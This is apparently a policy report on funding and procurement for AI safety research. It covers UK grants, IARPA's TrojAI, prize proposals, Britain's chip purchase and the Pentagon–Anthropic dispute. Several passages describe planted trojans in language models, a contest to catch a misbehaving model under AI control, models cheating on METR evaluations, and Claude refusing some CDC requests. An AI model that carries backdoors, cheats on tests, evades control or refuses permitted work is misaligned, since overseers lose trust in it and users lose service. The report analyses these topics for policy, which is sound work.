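*UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026), a post on a website for grant seekers, reports more than 800 applications for the funding from 466 institutions. If that is right, fewer than one in 13 succeeded. Some of the rejected proposals may have been weak, and some of the successful researchers might have found the money elsewhere. But with so many applicants unfunded, a modest grant has a good chance of paying for work that would not otherwise happen.

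The institute could find out by comparing narrow winners with narrow losers, as Howell did, if it kept the reviewers' scores. With 60 winners, such a comparison would detect only large effects, but later rounds would add to the sample. The first grants are still too recent for such a study.

It is unclear whether the private contributions increased total spending on safety research. OpenAI might have spent its £5.6 million on such research anyway. The fund may still have steered the research, because the institute chose the questions and the money went to independent researchers.

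### Public budgets beside private ones

The published amounts for these programmes add up to about $165 million, with pounds converted at $1.35:

| Programme | Form | Amount | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | Grants | £59 million | $80 million |
| Alignment Project | Grants, partly with private money | £27 million | $36 million |
| AI Cyber Challenge, with the bonus round | Prizes | $30.9 million | $31 million |
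| SABER, three contracts | Contracts | $12.6 million | $13 million |
| Grants for infrastructure and public services | Grants | Up to £4 million | $5 million |

The total omits TrojAI, whose cost is unknown, and the AI Cyber Challenge is not really AI safety research. Even so, the total is only about 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Half of Anthropic's computing commitments, spread evenly over ten years, would cost the same amount as this total every two and a half days. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project was about as much as the company earned in two hours.

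Companies' spending on safety is harder to measure than their revenue, because much of the work also improves the product. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, is both safety research and part of preparing the model for sale. If Anthropic spent 1% of its revenue on safety research, it would spend more in a quarter than all five programmes in the table over their full duration. Philanthropic spending overlaps with the public total, because foundations have put money into the Alignment Project.

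Public funding can matter even when the total is small by these comparisons. A public funder that is a very small part of the AI industry can still be the largest in the world on one narrow question, as the US government was for early computer chips. The funder has to choose a question that companies are neglecting and will continue to neglect, which ARIA found difficult to predict.

### Where a small budget is enough

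The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has argued for more federal spending on AI safety research. TrojAI's record supports that argument more strongly for some kinds of work than for others.

Shared tests are probably the best value. NIST ran the official evaluations for IARPA's TrojAI programme on a single machine with six graphics processors, which it later replaced with four newer ones. Anyone can use the results to compare methods on the same models, which remain available to researchers IARPA never funded.

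A small programme can also train researchers. TrojAI supported groups at universities including Purdue, Indiana and Boston for several years, long enough for students to do much of their doctoral work on the subject. Counting how many of those students still work on AI security would be a cheap way to measure the programme's lasting effect.

Public programmes have more difficulty with research that needs the newest models. The TrojAI testers trained models from scratch when they could, because this gave them more variety. Even small language models were too expensive to train that way, so the testers had to adapt models that companies had released. Reese and colleagues list larger models, reasoning models and AI agents among the areas the programme did not cover, and these are now the systems that most need testing.

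Researchers can sometimes work around this by paying for access. The Purdue team used OpenAI's customisation service to plant trojans in three of the company's models, then tested whether BAIT could find them. Using a new model can be cheap even when training one is very expensive. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, all seven teams together spent only $82,000 on language models.

Outside researchers cannot analyse a model's weights without access to them, and companies usually keep the weights of their best models secret. Nor can outside researchers repeat a company's training run to find out which step made the model unsafe. A larger grant would not solve either problem, because researchers also need the developer's permission.

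No published evaluation of these programmes appears to compare funded researchers with similar researchers who were not funded. The evidence that the programmes changed research consists of what the teams built, and most of it comes from people who ran the programmes or took part in them.

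## Proposals to pay for AI safety results instead of research effort

IARPA paid the TrojAI teams whether or not their detectors worked, and grants like the Alignment Project's also pay for effort. Several writers have proposed that a government or a rich donor should instead promise money for a safety result and pay only if somebody achieves it. No government appears to have adopted any of these proposals. The nearest public precedent is a British promise to buy AI chips, which rewards performance rather than safety.

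### Who would pay, and for what

The most detailed proposal is *Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024), from ZEW, an economic research institute in Germany. It proposes that the European Union pay AI developers whose models reach set levels of safety. Rehse and colleagues argue that a developer gains a lot from making its model more capable but bears only a fraction of the harm if the model spreads disinformation or helps someone build a weapon. They found that the EU's existing schemes to encourage AI rewarded capability or wider use.

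Delaney wrote *AI safety prizes* mainly for philanthropists, especially people who have become rich from AI. The essay recommends prizes when nobody can predict who will solve a problem but anyone can check the solution. Its most promising example is hardware that verifies how a data centre uses its computing power. Delaney also argues that donors whose investments are growing quickly should prefer to pay later. A reader replied that this helps only if the donor expects a higher return than the researcher does, because a researcher with equally good investments would value a delayed prize much less.

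A donor could also copy the top-up from the pneumococcal vaccine commitment by paying the seller a bonus whenever an AI company bought an approved safety tool, such as software for examining a model's internal workings. The donor would not have to pick the best tool, because the companies would choose what to buy. But they would tend to choose tools that improved their own products over tools that protected other people. A seller and a friendly customer could also fake sales to collect the bonus.

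In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) proposes an "AI Safety Charter" to American policymakers. Companies that led on safety would get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research. Arbel also proposes tax credits for safety research and for customers who use certified systems. To explain why rich companies need encouragement, Arbel points out that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but gave it only 1% to 2%. Even a credit that is tiny beside such a company's budget could influence how the company divides its resources.

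| Proposal | Who would pay | What would trigger payment |
|---|---|---|
| Safety milestones | European Union | A developer's model is the first to reach a milestone |
| Prize or purchase commitment for hardware | Mainly philanthropists | A device meets a specification |
| Price top-up for safety tools | Philanthropists | An AI company buys an approved tool |
| AI Safety Charter | US government | An agency buys from a company with charter status |

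The charter needs little new money because it applies to purchases that agencies would make anyway. For the same reason, it gives companies a weaker incentive than a promise to buy would. Arbel cites Operation Warp Speed as a precedent, but that program ordered a set number of doses, while a company could earn charter status and still sell the government nothing.

### Metric, test and payment in the ZEW scheme

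The ZEW scheme would work as follows:

1. With advice from a board of experts, the EU chooses what to measure. One measure covers a type of misbehaviour, such as making false statements when the user has asked for facts. Others cover the model's general usefulness, because a model that refused every request would never say anything false.
2. The EU sets a series of milestones, with larger payments for harder ones.
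3. Red teams try to make each model misbehave, and other people judge whether they succeeded. For general usefulness, the EU could use public blind tests such as Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them.
4. The first developer to reach a milestone gets the whole reward. The others can compete for the next one.

Rehse and colleagues hope that milestones will attract investment in AI safety, as scaling laws did for AI capability. Scaling laws describe how a model's performance improves as developers add data and parameters. Investors put billions of dollars into AI partly because developers could show this steady progress. Nobody knows whether safety can improve as predictably, and the scheme would pay developers nothing if they failed to find a way to achieve this.

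The main safeguard against gaming is to use several groups of testers with different methods. If the EU only checked whether a model used certain forbidden words, a developer could remove the words and leave the dangerous content. This trick is less likely to fool several red teams looking for different weaknesses.

A model can do better on safety tests simply because it is more capable, and adding more testers would not solve this problem. Arbel concedes that many safety benchmarks have this flaw. Factual accuracy, the ZEW brief's main example, is especially vulnerable because a model that knows more will probably make fewer mistakes. The EU might then pay for progress that was coming anyway, a fear ARIA had about its own funding when it cancelled its largest grant. The scheme's measures of usefulness don't prevent this, since they set a minimum level of ability and the problem comes from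 models that exceed it. One solution would be to pay only for a model that is safer than others of similar ability.

Paying only the first developer also does little to spread a safety method. The winner could keep the method secret, and its rivals would earn nothing by matching it. Rehse and colleagues say the EU could require participants to release their models openly, but only if this did not weaken the incentive to take part. The requirement would probably weaken that incentive for the leading companies, which sell access to models they keep private.

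### Finding out what developers need

The reward should be large enough to attract several serious competitors, but only the developers know how much that is, and they have a reason to exaggerate. Rehse and colleagues propose a survey method called choice-matching. Developers would register for the competition, and the EU would ask a random sample of them two questions:

- What is the smallest reward that would make you try to reach this milestone first?
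- How much would you pay for a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that most AI developers use?

The EU would then sell each developer GPUs at the price named by another developer that had asked for a similar reward. The brief assumes that developers with more expensive plans value GPUs more.

Suppose a developer needs a reward of €50 million and values a GPU at €30,000. If it claims to need €200 million, the EU matches it with a developer that values a GPU at €40,000, so the lying developer loses €10,000 on every GPU it has to buy. If the lie raises the reward by €10 million and the developer has a 20% chance of winning, it can expect to gain €2 million. The EU would have to make it buy at least 200 GPUs to offset that gain.

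Rehse and colleagues expect the method to discourage understatement as well, but it seems to encourage it, because a developer that claims to need very little gets its GPUs at a low price. Collusion is an even bigger problem. If every developer doubles its answer to the first question, the EU still matches the same pairs and charges the same prices, but it believes the reward has to be twice as large. Rehse and colleagues acknowledge this risk and think careful design could reduce it, but that may be difficult when only a few companies can build the most advanced models.

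If the EU is unsure how much to offer, the paper advises offering too much rather than too little. Kremer and colleagues gave similar advice about vaccine prices.

### How large the promise has to be

The entry condition for the vaccine commitment, pπ > R, also gives the minimum size of a commitment for AI safety. Suppose a project would cost a firm $50 million and has a 20% chance of success. The profit from success has to be at least

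**$50 million ÷ 0.2 = $250 million**

A prize of $250 million would be just enough, because the winner has little else to pay for. A purchase commitment would have to be much larger, because part of each payment covers the cost of making the device. If the firm earns a 25% margin on each device, the buyer would have to commit to $1 billion in purchases to provide the same $250 million.

These figures leave out the cost of financing. If the firm spends the $50 million at the start, waits five years for its reward and wants a return of 10% a year, the necessary profit rises to about $403 million.

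Competition also raises the minimum prize. Suppose five firms each spend $50 million, each has an independent 20% chance of success, and only the first to succeed gets the prize. There is a 67% chance that at least one will succeed, so each firm has a 13.4% chance of winning. The prize then has to be about $372 million for firms to expect to break even, before financing costs. Safeguarded AI, the Alignment Project, the AI Cyber Challenge, SABER and Britain's resilience grants have less than half that amount combined.

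On average, the funder in this example would pay 67% of $372 million, or about $250 million, the same amount the five firms spend on research. Giving each firm a $50 million grant would have the same total cost and the same chance of success, so paying for results doesn't make research cheaper on average. It can still be better if the funder doesn't know which firms to support, or if firms with their own money at stake work harder and abandon bad ideas sooner.

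Delaney warns that competitors for a single prize have less reason to share early findings, so several teams may repeat the same work. Smaller prizes for partial results, paid only if the team publishes those results, would reduce this duplication. Researchers without savings or investors may also need some money in advance.

Private demand would reduce the $250 million that the public buyer has to supply. If other customers would bring the successful firm $200 million of profit, the public buyer would only have to supply the remaining $50 million. A device that prevents a data centre from training powerful models would attract few private customers, because the data centre's owner gains little from installing it.

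### Writing a test for safety

The hardest part of all these proposals is describing the result precisely enough to check it, which a buyer must do before promising money for it. A buyer can easily check whether a model refuses a list of 1,000 dangerous requests, but the model may still help someone who words a request differently. The buyer wants a model that does no serious harm in any situation, and no test of reasonable length can establish that.

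Even a careful measurement may depend heavily on how the evaluator counts cheating. METR estimates the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating. If a contract had set a threshold between those figures, whether the model passed would have depended on that choice. METR was measuring capability, but a model could cheat on a safety test too, and the parties to a contract would have to agree how to count cheating before they knew what form it would take.

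The difficulty varies with the target. The terms in this table are illustrative.

| Target | What a contract could state | Who would judge | How a supplier could pass and miss the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device that lets a data centre run AI models but not train them | Slows normal use by no more than 5%; makes training at least 100 times slower; shows signs of tampering; costs less than $500 per chip | An engineering laboratory that tries to defeat the device | It blocks the training methods that the laboratory tries but not others |
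| Tool that finds planted faults in a model | Finds 90% of faults, with false alarms on no more than 1% of sound models | A testing body that keeps its models secret | It recognises how the testers plant faults but misses those of a real attacker |
| "Solving alignment" | A panel of experts agrees, with high confidence, that the problem is solved | The panel | It persuades the panel with a solution that later fails |

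The device is the easiest to specify. The AI Futures Project, a research group, has argued for converting data centres so that they can run existing models but not train new ones. Delaney suggests a prize for a working prototype or a commitment to buy a set number of devices. Engineers could measure every property in the table, but the owner of a data centre might still find a way round the device. For example, in some training methods a model attempts a problem many times and is then trained on its best attempts. A converted data centre could produce the attempts and send them elsewhere for training. Installing the devices would also require the owners' consent or a law, even after a government had bought them.

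TrojAI has shown that a government can test tools for finding faults planted in models, known as trojans, and private sponsors have tried a small prize. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 to anyone who could find the hidden trigger in a model they had tampered with. But a tool can pass a test like TrojAI's and still be of little use in practice. If half the models have trojans, as in TrojAI's tests, about 99% of the alarms from a tool that just met the terms in the table would be correct. If only one real model in 1,000 had a trojan, about 8% would be correct, because nearly all the alarms would come from sound models. A contract should therefore set the limit on false alarms according to how common the fault is likely to be outside the test.

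Delaney puts AI control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to, somewhere between hardware and alignment. A contest could give each team a weak model and a fixed amount of computing power to catch the harmful actions of a stronger model that the organisers had trained to misbehave. The organisers could count the actions each team caught, but they could not be sure that a dangerous model would behave like the one they had trained.

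Delaney doubts that anyone can write a detailed technical test for alignment itself. The essay considers a prize, perhaps of billions of dollars, that a diverse panel of safety researchers would award only if highly confident that the problem was solved. But competitors could try to impress the panel rather than solve the problem, and researchers might worry that the panel would fail to recognise a true solution. If a firm thinks there is only a 50% chance that the panel would accept its successful solution, the $250 million minimum prize doubles to $500 million. Delaney concludes that a single large prize is probably not the best approach, because progress is likely to come in many small steps.

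A reader of Delaney's essay suggested having juries award prizes long after the work was done. For each year from 2027, a jury would award $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well that year, and nine more juries would each award another $10 million for the same year's work at later dates. Covering ten years of work would cost $1 billion. With hindsight, the juries would know much more about which research had mattered, and nobody would have to write a test in advance. But researchers would have to guess what ten future juries would value, so the prizes might reward good work more than they influenced what people chose to work on.

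### Britain's commitment to buy AI chips

In November 2025 the British government promised to spend up to £100 million on AI chips for public supercomputers. The promise was subject to due diligence, so it was not yet binding (UK Government, 2025). The government would buy the chips only once they reached "a high performance benchmark", according to a ministerial statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025). *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* reports that the promise copied the way Britain had bought COVID vaccines. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary at the time, conceded that £100 million "sounds small" beside American and Chinese spending.

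The UK Government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) raised the amount to £150 million in June, for new types of inference chip, which run trained AI models. The government intended to award the contract that summer and then spend another £250 million on specialised chips. Both purchases are for a new £750 million supercomputer.

Progress has been slower than planned. In its *Expression of Interest* (2026), updated on 29 July, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) still described the commitment as "upcoming" and expected the first chips to be in use in early 2028. By the July update, the government had decided to abolish the department, according to The News' *Britain bets on chips to power its AI ambitions*. The government does not appear to have announced a winner by early December 2026.

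Some important terms are also unclear. The hardware plan's procurement section gives no figure for the benchmark, the price of a chip or the number of chips. The News reports that the £150 million is for chips from British companies, but Raconteur's *UK AI funding* found no guarantee that British suppliers would get the money. A chip designer would need all these details to decide whether to start a new project. Gavi gave vaccine manufacturers this kind of information when it published its target product profile and price cap.

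The commitment probably comes too late to start much new research. A chip due to run in a supercomputer by early 2028 must already be well into development, like the two pneumococcal vaccines that GSK and Wyeth had nearly finished. The strongest firms also have plenty of private money. Fractile, a British designer of inference chips, raised more than £500 million in November 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. The investors included two public funds, but the round was more than three times the size of the whole commitment.

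A smaller firm may benefit more from having the government as its first customer. According to the hardware plan, private buyers will trust a new chip more once a public supercomputer has used it. Oriole Networks, which makes optical connections for data centres, told Raconteur that "the key shift" was the government becoming a customer as well as an investor.

Testing is a large expense even for chips. ARIA is putting £50 million into a laboratory where companies can try new AI hardware on realistic tasks, and the hardware plan adds at least £20 million. Together these sums are almost half as large as the commitment, though the laboratory does more than test chips for it. A public buyer of AI safety results would also need somewhere to test them, and they would probably be harder to test than chips.

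Britain has been quicker to award contracts that pay for development. On 2 December 2026 it announced the first two winners in a £180 million programme that pays small firms to develop AI for public bodies, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. One will help the armed forces run AI across their systems, and the other will try to make the government's computing cheaper. An agency can sign this sort of contract without first deciding exactly how well the product must perform.

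The government could include a safety requirement in the £250 million follow-on purchase, such as chips that help an inspector verify how a data centre is using them. This is close to what Delaney wants philanthropists to pay for. The hardware plan's procurement section does not propose such a requirement, although the plan says that public buyers can set expectations for security as well as performance, and it provides £18 million for research on secure hardware.

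## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also use purchase conditions to press suppliers to drop safety restrictions. In 2026 the US Defense Department required its AI suppliers to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on its Claude models, and the department excluded the company from defence work.

Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million, but the exclusion threatened billions of dollars of other business. The dispute therefore tests whether a buyer can change a supplier's behavior by threatening losses much larger than the buyer's own spending.

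### The contract and the two restrictions

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these facts as undisputed. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of checks, and it recorded no supply chain risk from the company before March 2026.

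Anthropic protects the ordinary version of Claude by training it to behave well, running software that detects and sometimes blocks harmful use, and making customers agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov had looser protections. Its monitoring software could record risk scores but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce that policy.

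In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic agreed to remove most restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into all the department's AI purchasing contracts.

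Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February and gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies needed for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February.

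### The ban and the designations

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have stopped an aircraft maker that supplies the military from using Claude in its accounts department. Government lawyers later conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to go that far.

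The formal decisions of 3 March were narrower. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. But civilian agencies were still following the president's order. The Treasury removed Claude from its systems, and the health department announced plans to disable it.

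On 2 March Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, signed the memorandum that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Talks continued, and on 4 March he emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

### Who decides how the military uses AI

The department mainly argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations its software supports. The law limits what the armed forces may do, and commanders answer to elected leaders, while a supplier that adds its own limits answers to neither voters nor Congress. Officers may also discover during an operation that software they rely on will not do a lawful task. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. Contractors face the problem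 too. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael told CNBC in November that the department's supply chain consists largely of weapons developers, who cannot use a model that forbids weapons development.

Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that the department cannot base its plans on a vital supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of its product.

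Anthropic had different reasons for its two restrictions. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. It called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights and argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. More capable models might remove the first objection, but they would strengthen the second. The company also said that nobody had publicly applied the supply chain label to an American firm before, and that the department was punishing it for speaking out.

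The lawsuits were about whether the government could go further than ending its own purchases of Claude. Neither side claimed that the department had to buy Claude, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws with different definitions of a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

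| | Defence procurement law of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| How | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
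| Ruling | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that openly insisting on contract terms did not make a company an adversary that might commit sabotage. Michael's four-page memorandum was the department's only analysis of the risk, and one of its reasons was that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government's other actions did not suggest that it feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential to national security, and by April officials were discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that can find security flaws in software.

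The memorandum also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the department had installed it, and the government dropped the claim. The remaining concern was that a future version might contain hidden flaws. Judge Lin noted that the department tests each version before using it and had offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate. The TrojAI programme's difficulty in finding hidden triggers in language models gives this concern some support, but the concern applies to every AI supplier and is not a reason to exclude only Anthropic.

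At the D.C. Circuit, by contrast, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI. The department had never punished Anthropic during years of public advocacy, and had kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the court also accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude.

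Both courts had evidence for their view of the motive. The Pentagon probably would not have excluded Anthropic if the company had not refused, since its earlier advocacy had brought no penalty. But a contract dispute alone does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop military suppliers from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Judge Lin's explanation that Hegseth wanted to make an example of the company fits that order better. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower designation under the 2018 law.

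The California court has granted a permanent injunction, according to another article in the National Law Review, but the designation under the 2018 law still binds contractors. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse expects it to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

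### When training a model counts as manipulating it

The D.C. Circuit's ruling depends on the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 law. Anthropic argued that it should cover only hostile acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". The majority took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating the model, whatever its reasons.

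Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that a defence system would "fail to engage", because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The court also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests. In one, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

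This can be reconciled with the finding in California that Anthropic could not enforce the department's usage policy by technical means. Anthropic could not change a model that the department was already using, but it could train the next one to refuse more. The department would still test the new model and could decline to install it, so the risk was real but smaller than the phrase "fail to engage" suggests.

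Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that "manipulate" should be read in light of the hostile acts listed before it. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor that enforces lawful restrictions in good faith must give in to the secretary or risk being called a national security threat.

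The ruling doesn't make safety training illegal, and the secretary can exclude a supplier only after finding that the risk is significant, that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with biological weapons. If such training counts as manipulation, the definition covers all these developers, and only the secretary's judgement determines which ones the department excludes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether the same reasoning would apply to a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer for not paying.

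The ruling mainly threatens safety features that stop the user from doing something, which are often the ones that protect other people. Features that serve the user are in little danger, because the department wants models that resist hackers and give accurate answers. A developer that wants defence contracts now has a reason to make restrictions on the user easy to remove from the version it sells to the government. It could leave them in the version it sells to everyone else, as Anthropic did with Claude.

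### The contract and the larger threat

Anthropic's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year in February 2026, according to Particle News. The contract would have been a very small part of that even if the department had spent up to the ceiling.

| | Amount | Share of $14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Whole contract in one year | $200 million | 1.4% |
| Contract spread evenly over two years | $100 million a year | 0.7% |
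| Loss that Anthropic feared in 2026, taking "multiple billions" as at least two | $2 billion or more | 14% or more |

Anthropic told the California court that it could lose "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026 if all the measures stood, including 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the department. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company, worried about the government's actions. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

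These were a litigant's estimates, but the D.C. Circuit saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" when it refused in April to suspend the designation, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which relays reports from Reuters and Al Jazeera, says Anthropic still claims to have missed out on billions in business.

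Anthropic's revenue still grew very quickly. Particle News put it at a yearly rate of $47 billion by the time the company filed confidentially for its share sale, and third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion implies a yearly rate of about $68 billion. At the latter rate, the whole contract would be 0.3% of a year's revenue. In November, investors paid $81.3 billion for shares in the company.

Judge Lin gave Anthropic's growth little weight as evidence, because her preliminary injunction had protected the company since 26 March from the measures she was reviewing. But the injunction did not cover the designation under the 2018 law, which stayed in force throughout. The growth is therefore fairly good evidence that a ban on Claude in defence contracts was not enough to cripple Anthropic. It is very little evidence of what Hegseth's wider boycott would have done, since that lasted less than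 a month.

The designation may still reduce Anthropic's business more than its legal scope suggests. Contractors have to certify that they do not use its products to perform certain federal contracts, and it is unclear from the rules whether this covers a payroll system or a company-wide tool. The National Law Review expects some contractors to drop Anthropic entirely to avoid the question.

### Why the threat failed

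The department threatened business worth at least ten times the value of its contract with Anthropic, so its spending did not limit the size of the threat. In the supplier's formula, the potential loss of other business far exceeded the profit on government sales. The budget argument therefore gives the wrong reason for Anthropic's refusal, that the department was too small a customer to have much influence.

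The budget argument also fails to explain what happened before the threat. In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions for a customer whose contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. The concession was minor because it applied only to the government's use of Claude. Anthropic kept the two restrictions it considered essential, saying that dropping them would erode its founding purpose.

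Doubts about the threat's legality probably made it easier for Anthropic to refuse. If Anthropic had thought the wider ban had a one in five chance of surviving in court, a potential loss of $2 billion would have meant an expected loss of $400 million, still twice the contract's ceiling. Giving in would therefore have made financial sense unless Anthropic expected it to seriously harm the company in other ways, such as by driving away staff or customers who had chosen it for its caution.

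The department also needed Claude. Hegseth told Anthropic that the model had "exquisite capabilities", and Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. Excluding a supplier costs a government very little money, but the government has to find a replacement and manage without the product until it does. An agency's threat to exclude a supplier would be much more convincing if the agency could switch to another in a week.

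Giving in might not have ended the dispute. The government later told the California court that it feared Anthropic might secretly change its models regardless of what the contract allowed. Judge Lin inferred that the company could not have avoided the measures by accepting the terms. Anthropic did not know this in February, but a threat has less effect on a supplier that doubts the buyer will withdraw it once the supplier complies.

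### OpenAI's agreement

A threat that fails against one supplier may still influence others. Judge Lin thought the government's public attack on Anthropic was presumably aimed at other AI companies and defence contractors. Within hours of the ban on Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. OpenAI may have signed for ordinary commercial reasons, since Hegseth had already told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the concerns Anthropic had.

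Anthropic's and OpenAI's known terms differ mainly in the kind of safeguard. Anthropic wanted a contract that ruled out two uses. Hegseth's January order requires any new AI contract to allow every lawful use, so a supplier that signs one cannot use the contract to rule out a lawful use. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" instead. In a leaked internal memorandum, Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater", although he was not a neutral judge of a rival's deal.

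| | Anthropic's proposal | OpenAI's agreement, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful uses | All except mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | All, if the January order applies |
| Safeguard | A ban written into the contract | A "safety layer" agreed with the department |
| Department's response | Refused, then excluded the supplier | Accepted |

The court's order does not describe how the safety layer works. If the layer blocks some lawful uses, the department has accepted from OpenAI something close to what it refused from Anthropic. Otherwise, the layer could still catch mistakes or stop individual users from breaking the rules, but it would not prevent the two uses Anthropic objected to where they are legal. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, blocking lawful tasks might also count as manipulation, so OpenAI would depend on the department's continued consent.

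Some OpenAI and Google employees who build AI systems filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic's case. They did so in their personal capacities and against their employers' commercial interests.

### Whether the dispute affected safety research

No source documents a change in AI safety research caused by the dispute. The nearest thing is a brief to the California court in which 38 employees of major AI companies predicted that the government's actions would discourage "professional debate" about the risks of advanced AI and how to reduce them. The court order gives no example of a researcher who dropped a project or withheld a result.

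The dispute was also unlikely to change research directly. The two restrictions on Claude Gov existed only in the usage policy, so Anthropic could have removed them by signing an agreement, without doing any research. A buyer could instead have treated Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons as a research problem, by stating how reliable a model must be before it controls a weapon and paying for the work needed to meet that standard and test for it.

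## Contract terms for AI bought by US federal agencies and cities

The Pentagon demanded "any lawful use" terms only from its own suppliers. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that set the car standards of the 1960s, proposed a similar term for the AI it helps other agencies buy. GSA dropped the proposal in June after suppliers objected. The contract clause it put into effect on 19 October mostly protects government data. The clause also lets agencies test AI models for safety, but it does not appear to require new safety research.

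### From White House policy to a contract clause

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. Under President Biden, it issued a memorandum on using AI in March 2024 and another on buying it in October. The Trump administration replaced both in April 2025. The new purchasing memorandum made it policy to buy American AI as far as possible, according to Mondaq (2026), and limited suppliers' use of government data to train models.

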